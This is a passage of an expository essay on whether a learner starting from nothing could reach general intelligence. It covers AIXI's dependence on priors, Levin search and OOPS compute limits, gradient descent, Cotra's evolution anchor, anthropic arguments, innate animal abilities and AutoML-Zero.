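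Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" makes every action look equally good to an agent that lives *m* cycles. The first *m* bits of every program scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment, and all the scrambling patterns are equally likely. The computer that defines this prior is plainly artificial, because it has no program of *m* bits or fewer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

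These results also weaken the claims that AIXI is optimal. When agents are scored by their average reward under an ordinary prior, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the worst possible. An agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the best possible if the prior used for scoring is chosen to suit it. Pareto optimality is worthless here because every policy has it. If a rival policy does better in one environment, another computable environment rewards the original policy forever for its choice at a point where the two differ, and gives the rival nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of universal computer.

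Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter call the computers in their proofs unnatural. But they have no definition of "natural", so they can't guarantee that a reasonable-looking language avoids milder versions of the problem.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would by following its prior alone. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal computer is used. However, the agent has to try actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also allows it to fall into an inescapable trap with no rewards, since no agent could do better from there. Another remedy is to consider only environments in which every mistake can be repaired. In these environments, an agent approaches the best possible behaviour without extra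 exploration if it can see the current state, what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action, and it looks ever further ahead.

A bad language does less harm to Levin search and OOPS, because their tests don't depend on the prior. It can delay a solution for longer than anyone could wait, but the search will still accept the solution once it finds it.

### Charging for running time

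The standard prior does not account for how long a program runs, so it may give high weight to hypotheses that no learner has the resources to compute. Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, gives low probability to data that take a long time to compute. A simple way to do this is to divide a program's usual weight by its running time, so that a program of *l* bits that runs for *t* steps has weight (2^-*l*)/*t*. Suppose a 20-bit program that takes 2^40 steps and a 40-bit program that takes 2^10 steps both fit the data. The standard prior gives the shorter program about a million times more weight. After the division, the weights are 2^-60 and 2^-50, so the faster program has 1,024 times the weight of the shorter one. Levin search ranks programs in the same way.

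This change makes exact prediction computable, which Solomonoff's is not, but the computation is still slow. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a variant that learns to predict any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time. Computing their prior takes at most doubly exponential time, and they prove that polynomial time is not enough. A doubly exponential bound such as 2^(2^*n*) reaches about 10^308 steps for ten bits of data. If the data come from a polynomial-time program, exponential time suffices. They also show that Schmidhuber's original version predicts deterministic sequences of this kind, but leave open how well it predicts sequences that involve chance.

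The speed prior builds in another assumption, that a quick computation produced the observations. This is convenient because a learner with limited time couldn't test the slow explanations anyway, but it may be wrong for data produced by a very long process. The prior also still depends on the programming language, because an interpreter adds to both a program's length and its running time.

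## How large a program can search find on real computers?

The programming language determines how long a solution is, and the computing budget determines how long a solution a learner can find. Levin search takes about 2^l × *t* steps to find a program of *l* bits that takes *t* steps to run and test. With a budget of *T* steps, it can therefore find programs of up to about

$$l = \log_2\frac{T}{t}$$

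bits. Constant factors in the search take away another bit or two.

The largest amount of computing publicly known to have been used to train an AI system is about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, for xAI's language model Grok 4, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computing AI uses. Companies often keep such figures secret, so there may well be larger ones. Suppose Levin search ran for the same number of steps, and the solution took a billion steps to run and test, or about a second on an ordinary processor. A new learning method could easily need that long, because testing it means letting it learn something. *T*/*t* would then be 5 × 10^17, and the search would find programs of up to about 59 bits, or a little over seven characters of text.

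| Steps to run and test the solution | Longest program for 5 × 10^26 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89 bits |
| 1,000 | 79 bits |
| 1 million | 69 bits |
| 1 billion | 59 bits |
| 1 trillion | 49 bits |

More money helps very little, because doubling the budget adds only one bit. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether anyone will use 10^27 operations on a single model before June 2027. That would be twice the figure for Grok 4 and would extend the search from 59 bits to 60. In December 2025 the largest data centre could do a little over 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site to be capable of over 225 a month by the end of 2027, which would add about three and a half bits.

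Blind search also cannot use all the progress that benefits neural networks. Genewein and colleagues get their tenfold yearly growth in effective computing by multiplying three factors: about 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Levin search is already close to the fastest possible search for a given bias, so better algorithms can improve it little. Cheaper hardware and more spending together add about two bits a year to the length of the programs it can find.

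### Steps and arithmetic operations

The figure of 59 bits wrongly counts each arithmetic operation as a program step. Chips for training neural networks perform the same operation on large blocks of numbers at once, so they are much less suited to a program search, which runs huge numbers of different programs that may each branch differently. In the OOPS experiment, a 1.5 GHz processor ran one to two million steps a second, or roughly 1,000 clock cycles per step. If each step of the larger search also took 1,000 operations, the search would reach 49 bits instead of 59. A better interpreter would recover some of these ten bits.

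The formula can also underestimate the size of program that search can find. The Hanoi solver that OOPS found makes 11 moves to solve the puzzle with one, two and three disks, and takes about 30 steps per move. Including the time to build its procedure, it needs about 500 steps. OOPS spent 281 billion steps on the three-disk task before it found the solver, so the formula predicts a program of 29 bits, but the solver had 33. OOPS did better than predicted mainly because most programs failed early and left their share of time unused.

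### What would fit

A modern budget of 5 × 10^26 steps is enough to find a program of up to 80 bits that runs for 500 steps. That would be ample for the Hanoi solver as OOPS found it, at 33 bits with the help of the earlier solution and 44 without. It would not be enough without Schmidhuber's ready-made instructions for recursion. Written out in basic instructions, the same solver has about 240 bits, and even a version half that length would exceed the limit by 40 bits.

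Learning programs are longer. A bare training loop for a small neural network takes about 150 characters, or 1,200 bits, if it uses one-letter names and a language that already has matrix multiplication, random numbers and exponentials. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, guessed that a good compressor would shorten program code by a factor of two or perhaps three, not counting savings from long names. That would reduce the loop to 400 to 600 bits. The estimate is rough, and there may be a much shorter learning method that nobody has thought of, but it would have to be about one-seventh as long before a search with the largest known budget could find it.

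### A computer as heavy as the sun

Schmidhuber asked in 2002 how far OOPS could get if physics were the only constraint. He used a limit associated with the physicist Hans Bremermann, which says that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 10^51 operations a second. Heat would become a problem long before computers reached that limit, because ordinary computers give off heat whenever they erase information. Computers whose steps can run backwards could avoid this, and OOPS would suit them well because it undoes the effects of every program it tests.

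The sun has a mass of about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, so a computer of that mass could perform 2 × 10^81 operations a second. Schmidhuber estimated that in one minute it might find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps, but that 300-bit programs of this type would remain out of reach for centuries.

The arithmetic supports Schmidhuber. In a minute the computer performs about 10^83 operations. Dividing by 10^20 gives a limit of 209 bits, or about 206 after the constant factors in OOPS. A thousand years of running time would add only 29 bits. A 300-bit program would take about 2 × 10^110 steps, which is 3 × 10^21 years. Finishing in 300 years would require the mass of about 10^19 suns, but fewer than a million stars lie within 300 light years of Earth. His own reason was that the speed of light limits how fast a computer could gather more mass.

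A training loop for a small neural network would therefore be too long for blind search to find, even with the whole sun, unless it could be compressed to about half the lower estimate.

### The forecast of a billionfold speed-up

Schmidhuber was more hopeful about the near future. He assumed that computers become 1,000 times faster at the same price every decade, and so 10^9 times faster over thirty years.

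Prices have improved much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* examines 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that the speed a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. It also cites a tenfold gain every 7.7 years since 1940 for ordinary processors. A newer Epoch AI analysis of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 finds a faster gain of 49% a year, close to the factor of 1.5 a year that Genewein and colleagues give for the past six decades. The table extends each rate over thirty years.

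| Rate | Doubling time | Gain in 30 years | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 2002 | 1.0 years | 1 billion | 30 |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 4,700 | 12 |
| Ordinary processors since 1940 | 2.3 years | 7,900 | 13 |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 160,000 | 17 |

The figure for AI chips is generous, because it assumes they run at their theoretical peak speed and counts low-precision arithmetic in full, although program search has little use for such arithmetic.

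With the factor of 10^9, Schmidhuber expected OOPS to learn the 20-disk Hanoi puzzle from scratch in a day or so, without boosts or easier tasks. His calculation was reasonable. The seven essential instructions have a probability of 1/73^7, and the solver runs for 32 million steps on twenty disks, so the search takes up to 3.5 × 10^20 steps, ignoring constant factors. This would take 2.7 days at a billion times the original speed. At the measured rates, a computer of the same price in 2032, when the thirty years are up, would need about 46 to 1,600 years.

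However, he also pointed out that supercomputers and large networks could provide such speed-ups much earlier, and he was right. Even at 1,000 operations per step, the 20-disk search would use less than a thousandth of the computing that went into Grok 4. Spending on computing has grown enough to make up for the slower hardware, though only for those who can afford it.

### Ten small jumps

A learner that can store the programs it finds and build on them doesn't have to find a long program in a single search, because only the next addition has to be short. Schmidhuber's limit for the sun applies to each addition, but it doesn't restrict how much the learner may accumulate over many tasks.

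Solomonoff measures such additions by their conceptual jump size, *t*/*P*, where *P* is the solution's current probability. In his mid-1980s paper *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, he explains it with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but a different price and a different chance of winning. A gambler who wants to spend as little as possible before winning should take the bet with the best chance per dollar. For a searcher, time takes the place of money, so it should test the candidates with the smallest *t*/*P* first. A program with a probability of 1/1,000 that takes one second has a jump size of 1,000 seconds, so it comes before a program with a probability of 1/100 that takes twenty seconds, which has a jump size of 2,000 seconds.

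*A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, by Grace Solomonoff, quotes Ray Solomonoff's recollection that before he met Levin, he used this ratio as a rough estimate of how long a search would take, but had no proof that a search could achieve it. Levin's method provided that proof. Solomonoff chose the name "conceptual jump size" by analogy with the way people solve problems.

Suppose a task needs 300 bits of code and each test takes 1,000 steps, on a computer that runs a billion steps a second. Finding all 300 bits at once takes about 6 × 10^76 years. If ten tasks in a row each need 30 new bits, each search takes 18 minutes, and the learner finishes in three hours. It will probably also need some bits to name the stored code it reuses. If that adds eight bits to each of the last nine searches, the total rises to about a month, which is still feasible.

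A single large jump would make the search impractical. If nine of the jumps take 30 bits and the other takes 60, the learner needs more than 36,000 years, nearly all of them for the 60-bit jump. Search time therefore depends much more on the size of the largest jump than on the total length of what the learner must discover.

### Who supplies the steps?

In Solomonoff's scheme, a human trainer supplies them. One way to design a training sequence is to start with a hard problem that the trainer can already solve. The trainer writes the solution as a function and breaks it into simpler and simpler functions until only the language's built-in operations are left. The trainer then sets a problem for each function and gives the machine these problems in order from simplest to hardest. Once the machine is too complicated for the trainer to calculate jump sizes in advance, the trainer has to infer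 what it has learned from which problems it solves easily, as a teacher does with a human student.

This works only if somebody knows the answer and how to break it down. Solomonoff expected that the trainer would be unable to break down some leaps. He preferred to simplify the problem or give hints, but as a last resort he would program the missing function directly into the language, so that the machine didn't have to find it. He called this "Brain Surgery".

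In his abstracts, Solomonoff also writes that faster computers make training sequences much easier to design because they allow larger jumps between problems. This is true, but if computers get 1.5 times faster each year, ten years of progress add less than six bits to the largest feasible jump.

A learner could also make the jumps smaller itself by improving its probabilities. Solomonoff gives the example of a solution that takes a millionth of a second to test and has a probability of 10^-16. Its jump size is 10^10 seconds, which he gives as about 330 years. If the machine can compress its earlier solutions to half their length, and the new solution follows the same patterns, the probability rises to 10^-8 and the search takes 1.7 minutes. This shortens the program from 53 bits to about 27.

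The condition about patterns is hard to meet. His estimate that code would compress by a factor of two or three came from results on finished software, and new ideas are presumably the part of a program that is hardest to predict from earlier programs. He also noted that high compression needs a lot of text, so the learner would have to solve many problems to get the full benefit. In the OOPS experiment, the earlier solution shortened the Hanoi solver by a factor of only 1.3.

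Nobody can write a training sequence for discoveries that haven't been made yet. Grace Solomonoff's notes include Alex Solomonoff's suggestion to run short Levin searches on every piece of data available and use whatever regularities turn up as the training sequence. He thought this would be very slow, in part because a large body of data can be cut into pieces in very many ways, and the machine would have to search for a good one. Grace Solomonoff argues that people find new theories all the time, so a machine should be able to as well. That is a good reason to think such discoveries are possible, but people make them with a brain that already has a strong bias.

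### Work that someone has already done

Storing results reduces running time as well as program length. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) calls an output "deep" if producing it from a description close to the shortest possible takes a lot of computation. A deep output can become shallow for a system that has kept the products of earlier work. Sunehag defines a system's "grasp" of a task as the performance it can reach with different amounts of work, given a fixed limit on outside information. A system with little grasp may still succeed by "grind", which means doing a great deal of work.

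A chess program with an endgame table is a simple example. It can look up the results of positions with few pieces left instead of calculating them. Building the table takes a lot of computation but only has to be done once. Sunehag adds that playing games is not the most efficient way to build such a table. This is a difficulty for OOPS, which only stores programs that solved one of its tasks.

The work of acquiring an ability also counts. Sunehag uses the term "acquisition depth" for the least work needed to reach a state with a given ability. A programmer who calls a standard routine for solving equations benefits from work that others did decades ago, which a blank-slate learner would have to do itself. Because acquisition depth is a minimum, a learner that doesn't yet know what to build may need to do far more work.

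Over many stages, reuse can take a learner to results that would have been extremely deep from its starting point, which Sunehag calls "cumulative deepening". Solomonoff had the same hope, but here the measure is work. Cumulative deepening doesn't require each step to become easier. Suppose every improvement needs a jump one bit larger than the last, so that the work doubles each time. This fails Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement, that successors make comparable improvements with less work. But if the learner's owners quadruple its computing power every year, the largest jump it can make still grows by two bits a year, and it can keep improving for as long as its computing power keeps growing at that rate.

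### How gradient descent avoids the exponential cost

Suppose a lock opens for only one string of 300 bits and otherwise gives no feedback. Each wrong guess rules out only one of the 2^300 strings, so no method is better than trying them one by one. If the lock has a display that shows how many bits are correct, one can start with any string, flip the bits one at a time, and keep each flip that raises the number. This opens the lock after at most 301 readings. If the lock instead clicks each time the next block of 30 bits is correct, opening it takes up to 10 × 2^30 guesses, the same number of tests as for the learner with ten 30-bit jumps. Feedback on partial success can thus replace a teacher who sets easier tasks first.

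Solomonoff claimed that Levin search was close to optimal only for "Blind Search". A blind search tests whether a candidate works but gets no information about what to try next. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which is not blind. It calculates how a small change in each weight (an adjustable number in the network) would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

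The calculation is simple for a single weight *w* with error (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 0 the error is 9 and its slope is −6, so the weight should increase. If each step is a tenth of the slope, *w* becomes 0.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, and after twenty steps *w* is within 0.04 of it.

The method works in the same way for a billion weights. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all of them, and takes only about twice as long as calculating the network's output. Training time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights and examples, whereas the time for blind search doubles with every bit. At 16 bits per weight, a billion weights contain 16 billion bits, about 270 million times as many as the 59 bits that blind search could reach. (The comparison flatters gradient descent somewhat, because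 a great many settings of the weights work about equally well, and a blind search would need to hit only one of them.)

Levin search can use partial credit in a limited way. For tasks that require reproducing a string of data, Alex Solomonoff suggests giving a program more time whenever it prints another correct bit, and less if it has printed nothing for a long while. This saves time on hopeless programs, but the search must still start each candidate separately. A program that gets most of the data right does not affect which programs the search tries next.

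Gradient descent is faster than a search through programs but much less general. It needs an error that changes gradually as the weights change, and the error rarely changes gradually when a program is edited. Replacing one instruction in a Hanoi solver usually produces an illegal move or an endless loop, and a nearly correct solution earns no credit. People also have to choose the network's structure in advance, which fixes what it can compute and often how much computing it does on each input. Finding a better structure, or a better rule for changing the weights, is again a search through programs unless someone can find a gradual measure of progress for that too.

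Gradient descent also has no general guarantee of finding a solution when one exists, because partial credit can lead away from it. Suppose the lock opens only for 300 ones, but its display shows the number of zeros. Anyone who tries to raise the displayed number ends up with 300 zeros and a closed lock. Levin search would open it fairly quickly, because a program that prints 300 ones is short.

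## Does evolution show that it can be done?

Natural selection began without brains or teachers and produced animals that learn and remember, including people. It is the only process we know of that has produced general learners without starting from any. It needs only organisms that vary, pass on their variations and differ in how many offspring they leave. If such a simple process could do this, a computer program that starts with equally little should be able to as well.

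Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. In one, evolution's success shows that the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way by comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. In the other, engineers run something like evolution on fast computers. Only the second version supports the case for a blank-slate learner, because engineers who work out a design for intelligence have already put in most of what the learner was supposed to find.

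### Why evolution was not a blind search

Baum's very rough estimate, cited by Shulman and Bostrom, is that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If each had tried a random genome, 10^40 creatures would have been enough to find one particular string of about 133 bits, while the human genome has about six billion. Even if a great many genomes would do equally well, evolution can't have worked by trying them blindly. Small improvements counted, since an animal that sees slightly better may leave slightly more offspring, and they were stored, since the offspring inherit them.

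Hall suspects that the way genes represent organisms also kept the search manageable, since evolution would otherwise have stalled at single cells. He quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who found it hard to see how one genetic scheme could cover every kind of animal and still let small genetic changes produce interesting changes in the animal. A representation in which small changes stay meaningful at every scale would have solved the problem that stopped Lenat's program AM.

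Hall thinks that programmers could probably adapt the technique for software once they understood it. That seems reasonable, but the designer would then be supplying it to the learner. Baum argues that the organisation of the genome was an important achievement of evolution, and it came before brains. A learner that really started from nothing would have to find its own equivalent.

### The price of a rerun

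Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computing it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. One of her six estimates, the "evolution anchor", assumes that training would need about as many operations as all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. She multiplies two rough figures:

- Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or some 10^16 seconds.
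- About 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time, and each brain performed 10,000 operations a second, which makes 10^25 operations a second in total.

The product is 10^41 operations. The figures for the average ancestor come from nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons, because our ancestors were small for most of that time. Today's seven billion or so people, at 10^15 operations a second each, would together perform nearly as many operations per second as the worms.

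Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead. They allow 10^24 for insects and raise the total to 10^25 to cover all other animals. They calculate that simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The lower figure looks like a slip, because the simplest model they describe takes at least one operation per neuron per second, which gives 10^34. With that correction, the full year takes between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations. Cotra's total is slightly below the low end of that range.

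Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimate how much computing the sunlight reaching the Earth could support at the efficiency of a human brain or body. Their draft gives upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 operations, close to Cotra's figure. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the limit holds only if less than a millionth of the sunlight since the first neurons is counted. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at Cotra's 10^15 operations a second, 6 × 10^40 operations take only as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in about 200 years.

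### The missing world

All these totals leave out the computation needed to simulate an environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that neurons respond to stimuli, so a computer that reran evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings too. Training the Go program AlphaGo similarly required simulating the board as well as the player. Nobody knows how detailed the simulated world would have to be. Sempere mentions the computer game Minecraft, which needs about 500 billion operations a second, and a supercomputer 100,000 times faster that would simulate only the atmosphere. Both figures are tiny next to 10^25, but a weather model is far too coarse to include the things that even a worm responds to.

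In the online discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, one reader estimated that adding 4 × 10^24 operations a second for the environment would raise the total by only 40%. That would provide about 10^12 operations a second for each 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, roughly the speed of a good graphics card. This might be enough for large animals, but if every worm needed 10^11 operations a second for its surroundings, the total would rise to about 10^48 operations.

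The figure of 10^41 may also be too high. Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Some of it drove contests between parasites and immune systems, for example, and in very dangerous places animals died too young to benefit from learning. Cotra adds that populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that luck often decided which animals survived. An engineer could avoid some of this waste by testing directly for the desired abilities. Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and see no good way to tell which.

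Cotra also compares the anchor with AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10^23 operations, which all the brains in her calculation together would have performed in a small fraction of a second. If gradient descent were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. The comparison is good evidence that engineers can do better than natural selection, but not that they can do so from scratch, because people designed AlphaStar's network and it began by imitating human games.

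### How soon could computers do 10^41 operations?

The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger than the largest publicly known training run, which used 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest run keeps growing about fivefold a year, roughly its recent pace, it will close the gap in about twenty years. An efficiency saving of ten orders of magnitude would cut this to six years, and including the worms' surroundings in the estimate would extend it to thirty.

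Growth is very unlikely to continue at this rate for twenty years. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so most of the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come from spending, which would have to increase by a factor of about 50 billion. Even a run that costs $10,000 today would then cost $500 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. If the budget stayed fixed, hardware gains alone would take about 80 years to close the gap.

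Energy is another limit. The best AI chips perform roughly 10^12 operations per joule. At that rate, 10^41 operations would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in 18,000 years. Generations also have to follow one another, so adding more chips can't shorten the run indefinitely.

Cotra gives the anchor a weight of only 10% as an estimate of the computing needed. She puts the probability that this much computing or less would be enough, using the methods of 2020, at about 90%. But in making that estimate she assumes that suitable data and environments are available, which the designer of a blank-slate learner can't assume.

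### We would see intelligence here in any case

Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who asks how hard it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Because of it, our existence may be almost no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, and the computation needed to simulate one Earth may be far too low an estimate of what a rerun requires. If only one planet with life in a million produces intelligence, a reliable rerun needs about a million simulated planets, or 10^47 operations.

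How much force this has depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. In one thought experiment, a coin toss decides whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone in the rooms. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times more likely than tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times more likely before you take your room number into account, so the two factors cancel.

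The self-indication assumption makes it 10^1000 times more probable that intelligence is easy to evolve than that it is hard, because easy evolution would produce that many more observers like us. No realistic evidence from biology could outweigh this. The assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if there is any chance that they do, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will find this hard to believe. If we use only the self-sampling assumption, with civilised beings as the reference class, our existence favours neither hypothesis, so we need evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort.

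Animals outside our own line of descent provide some evidence, because we would be here whether or not they were clever. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and one called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are a third case. So once simple nervous systems existed, fairly general learning probably didn't need extraordinary luck to evolve.

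But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems like theirs may have evolved only once. Something in that ancestor may have been both very unlikely and necessary for everything that followed. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lines but depend on some of the same proteins and genes. The octopus and the crow are therefore weakest as evidence about the beginning, which matters most for a learner that starts from nothing. They are also weak evidence about the last stretch, from crow-level to human-level intelligence, which happened only once. (That may be because the first species to manage it leaves no room for another.) In slides on the same subject, Shulman also raises the possibility that our common ancestor's brain happened to be unusually easy to extend.

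The timing of evolution gives a limit of another kind. Suppose that *n* steps were each so unlikely that they would normally take longer than the whole life of a planet. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is then proportional to *t*^*n*. If the Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and people appeared after 4.4 billion, the share of successful planets that finish as early as ours is

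$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^n = 0.8^n$$

This is 21% for seven steps but only about 1% for twenty, so a long series of lucky accidents is implausible. The calculation limits the number of such steps but not how unlikely each one was, so even a single step could be rare enough to make a rerun hopeless. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the same dates that the typical time needed to evolve intelligence is probably much longer than the lifetime of a planet. He saw no reason why the two should match, and the time needed evidently isn't much shorter.

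### Are infants blank slates?

Turing hoped that a child's brain would be mostly blank sheets. If it were, evolution would have produced a simple general learner, and a programmer might find one too. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour is not learned. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and colts walk within hours. Different species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind its biological parents dig. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them. Both learn particular faces by building on a structure that was already there.

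Natural selection tends to favour abilities that are present at birth. If one species can do almost everything at birth and another needs a month of practice to reach the same level, more of the first will survive that month. Learning is useful when the world changes too fast for genes to keep up. An animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit trees are.

Everything an animal inherits must fit in its genome. Zador calculates that the human brain has at least 10^14 connections, and that specifying each connection's target among 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits. A complete wiring list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck" and suspects it is useful, because short rules are more likely to work in new situations.

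This arithmetic can also support the other side, because if genes can't specify most connections individually, experience could set them. In the online discussion *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines*, a commenter replies that the neocortex, which makes up most of the human brain, learns its connection strengths during a person's life. Zador himself notes that the wiring for sight and hearing is quite similar, as one would expect if both used the same general learning circuit. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, think that children learn mainly from the huge amount of unlabelled information their senses provide. Zador accepts that no known theorem rules out a learning method powerful enough for this, but doubts that such a method could explain an animal that functions within hours of birth.

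Zador's group later tested whether ability can pass through such a bottleneck. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. They gave each of its neurons a binary label and trained a second, much smaller network to predict the strength of a connection from the labels at its two ends. They used these predictions as the first network's starting weights, trained it again, and repeated the cycle. The small network had 322 times fewer parameters than the first, but with the weights it generated, the first network recognised 94% of new digits before any further training, compared with 98% when fully trained.

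But the inherited structure didn't make the network a better learner. On a harder set of colour photographs, it started ahead of a network with random weights but improved at the same rate. A network that had inherited weights for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from scratch. In another test, inheriting only the first layers did help with a new task. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both the "evolution" and the learning, so the experiment shows that a small code can hold a useful skill, but not that natural selection would find such a code.

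Every newborn animal inherits the results of a very long search, so evolution doesn't show that an individual can start blank. The search itself started without knowledge, but in a world full of food, dangers and rivals. The rivals improved too, so the tests got harder without a teacher. Artificial evolution has no such supply of challenges, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* says that researchers have not yet managed to use it to discover powerful network designs systematically. Evolution is a good reason to believe that general learners can arise from a search that starts without knowledge, but people may lack the computing power to run such a search or be unable to build a world that presents similar challenges.

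## What have systems that started with little learned in practice?

Nobody has enough computing power to rerun evolution, but systems using much smaller searches have found learning rules, mastered chess and Go, and solved puzzles without training on other puzzles. Each system lacked something that people normally provide, such as a learning method or records of human play, and depended on its designers for the rest. AlphaZero (2018), AutoML-Zero (2020) and MuZero (2020) are old for this field, but they still show most clearly what a system can do without one of these things.

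### AutoML-Zero: a learning method from an empty program

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) at Google searched for complete learning methods. Each candidate was a program with three parts, all of which were empty when the search began. *Setup* ran once at the start of the program. *Predict* received an example and wrote its prediction in a fixed memory cell. *Learn* then received the correct answer and could change the memory.

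The language had 65 operations from school mathematics, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Real and colleagues left out derivatives so that the search would have to discover gradient descent.

They used artificial evolution. Each process kept a population of 100 to 1,000 programs and repeated these steps:

1. Pick ten programs at random and copy the best.
2. Usually change the copy, by adding or removing an instruction, rewriting one of the three parts at random, or altering one detail of an instruction.
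3. Add the copy to the population and remove the oldest program.

A program's score was its accuracy after learning small tasks, such as telling two kinds of object apart in shrunken photographs. The main experiment used 10,000 processes, and runs generally lasted five days. The reported speed was 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second per processor core, so a five-day run would have tested 9 to 43 trillion programs.

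There were too many possible programs for random search to find good ones. Even for fitting a linear formula to data, only about one random program in ten million did as well as a standard method, after Real and colleagues had removed unnecessary operations and fixed the program's length. Evolution was five times more efficient than random search on this task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

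In one experiment, neural networks generated the data for an evolutionary search over programs. With a single task, the search copied the generating network's weights into the program, which therefore didn't need to learn anything. With up to 100 tasks, each generated with different weights, no fixed set of weights worked for all of them. The search then produced a two-layer neural network and the code to train it by gradient descent, in 14 instructions. A learner gains little from discovering a learning method unless its tasks differ enough to make memorising useless.

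That experiment also allowed only the operations such a network needs. In the full language, choosing the 14 operations takes about 73 bits, and choosing their memory cells takes roughly another 80. Many reordered or relabelled versions would work equally well, so a blind search would not need all 150 or so bits, but trying 43 trillion programs covers only about 45 bits. Evolutionary search could go further because it built on small improvements.

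The main experiment dropped these restrictions. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new tasks. Real and colleagues then took the best program, tuned its constants and tested it on full-size photographs. It classified 84.1% correctly, against 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method. It also beat both on three other collections of pictures, leading the network by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. Its techniques included adding noise to the input, using steps of a standard size, and combining the weights from every stage of training. People had already invented all of these techniques, but none was built into the language the programs were written in.

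AutoML-Zero therefore discovered a learning method, which is rare. But its designers supplied the loop that presents examples one at a time, the division between predicting and learning, and a memory with separate places for numbers, vectors and matrices. This is largely why its training method took far fewer bits than the 400 to 600 estimated for a complete training loop. The designers also had to disentangle the evolved code by hand, because some constants came from calculations that gave good values only on the original tasks.

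The language had no function calls or loops, so evolution would have to discover each additional layer of a network separately. OOPS, by contrast, could call stored code. The search also did not improve itself, since it changed programs in the same way throughout.

Another set of experiments started from the 14-instruction network and varied the tasks. In 8 of 30 runs with only 80 training examples, evolution added noise that discourages memorising, which it never did with 800 examples. When training had to be short, all 30 runs produced a step size that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training could be longer. This is good evidence that a search can adapt a working learning method to its circumstances.

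### A learning rule made of numbers

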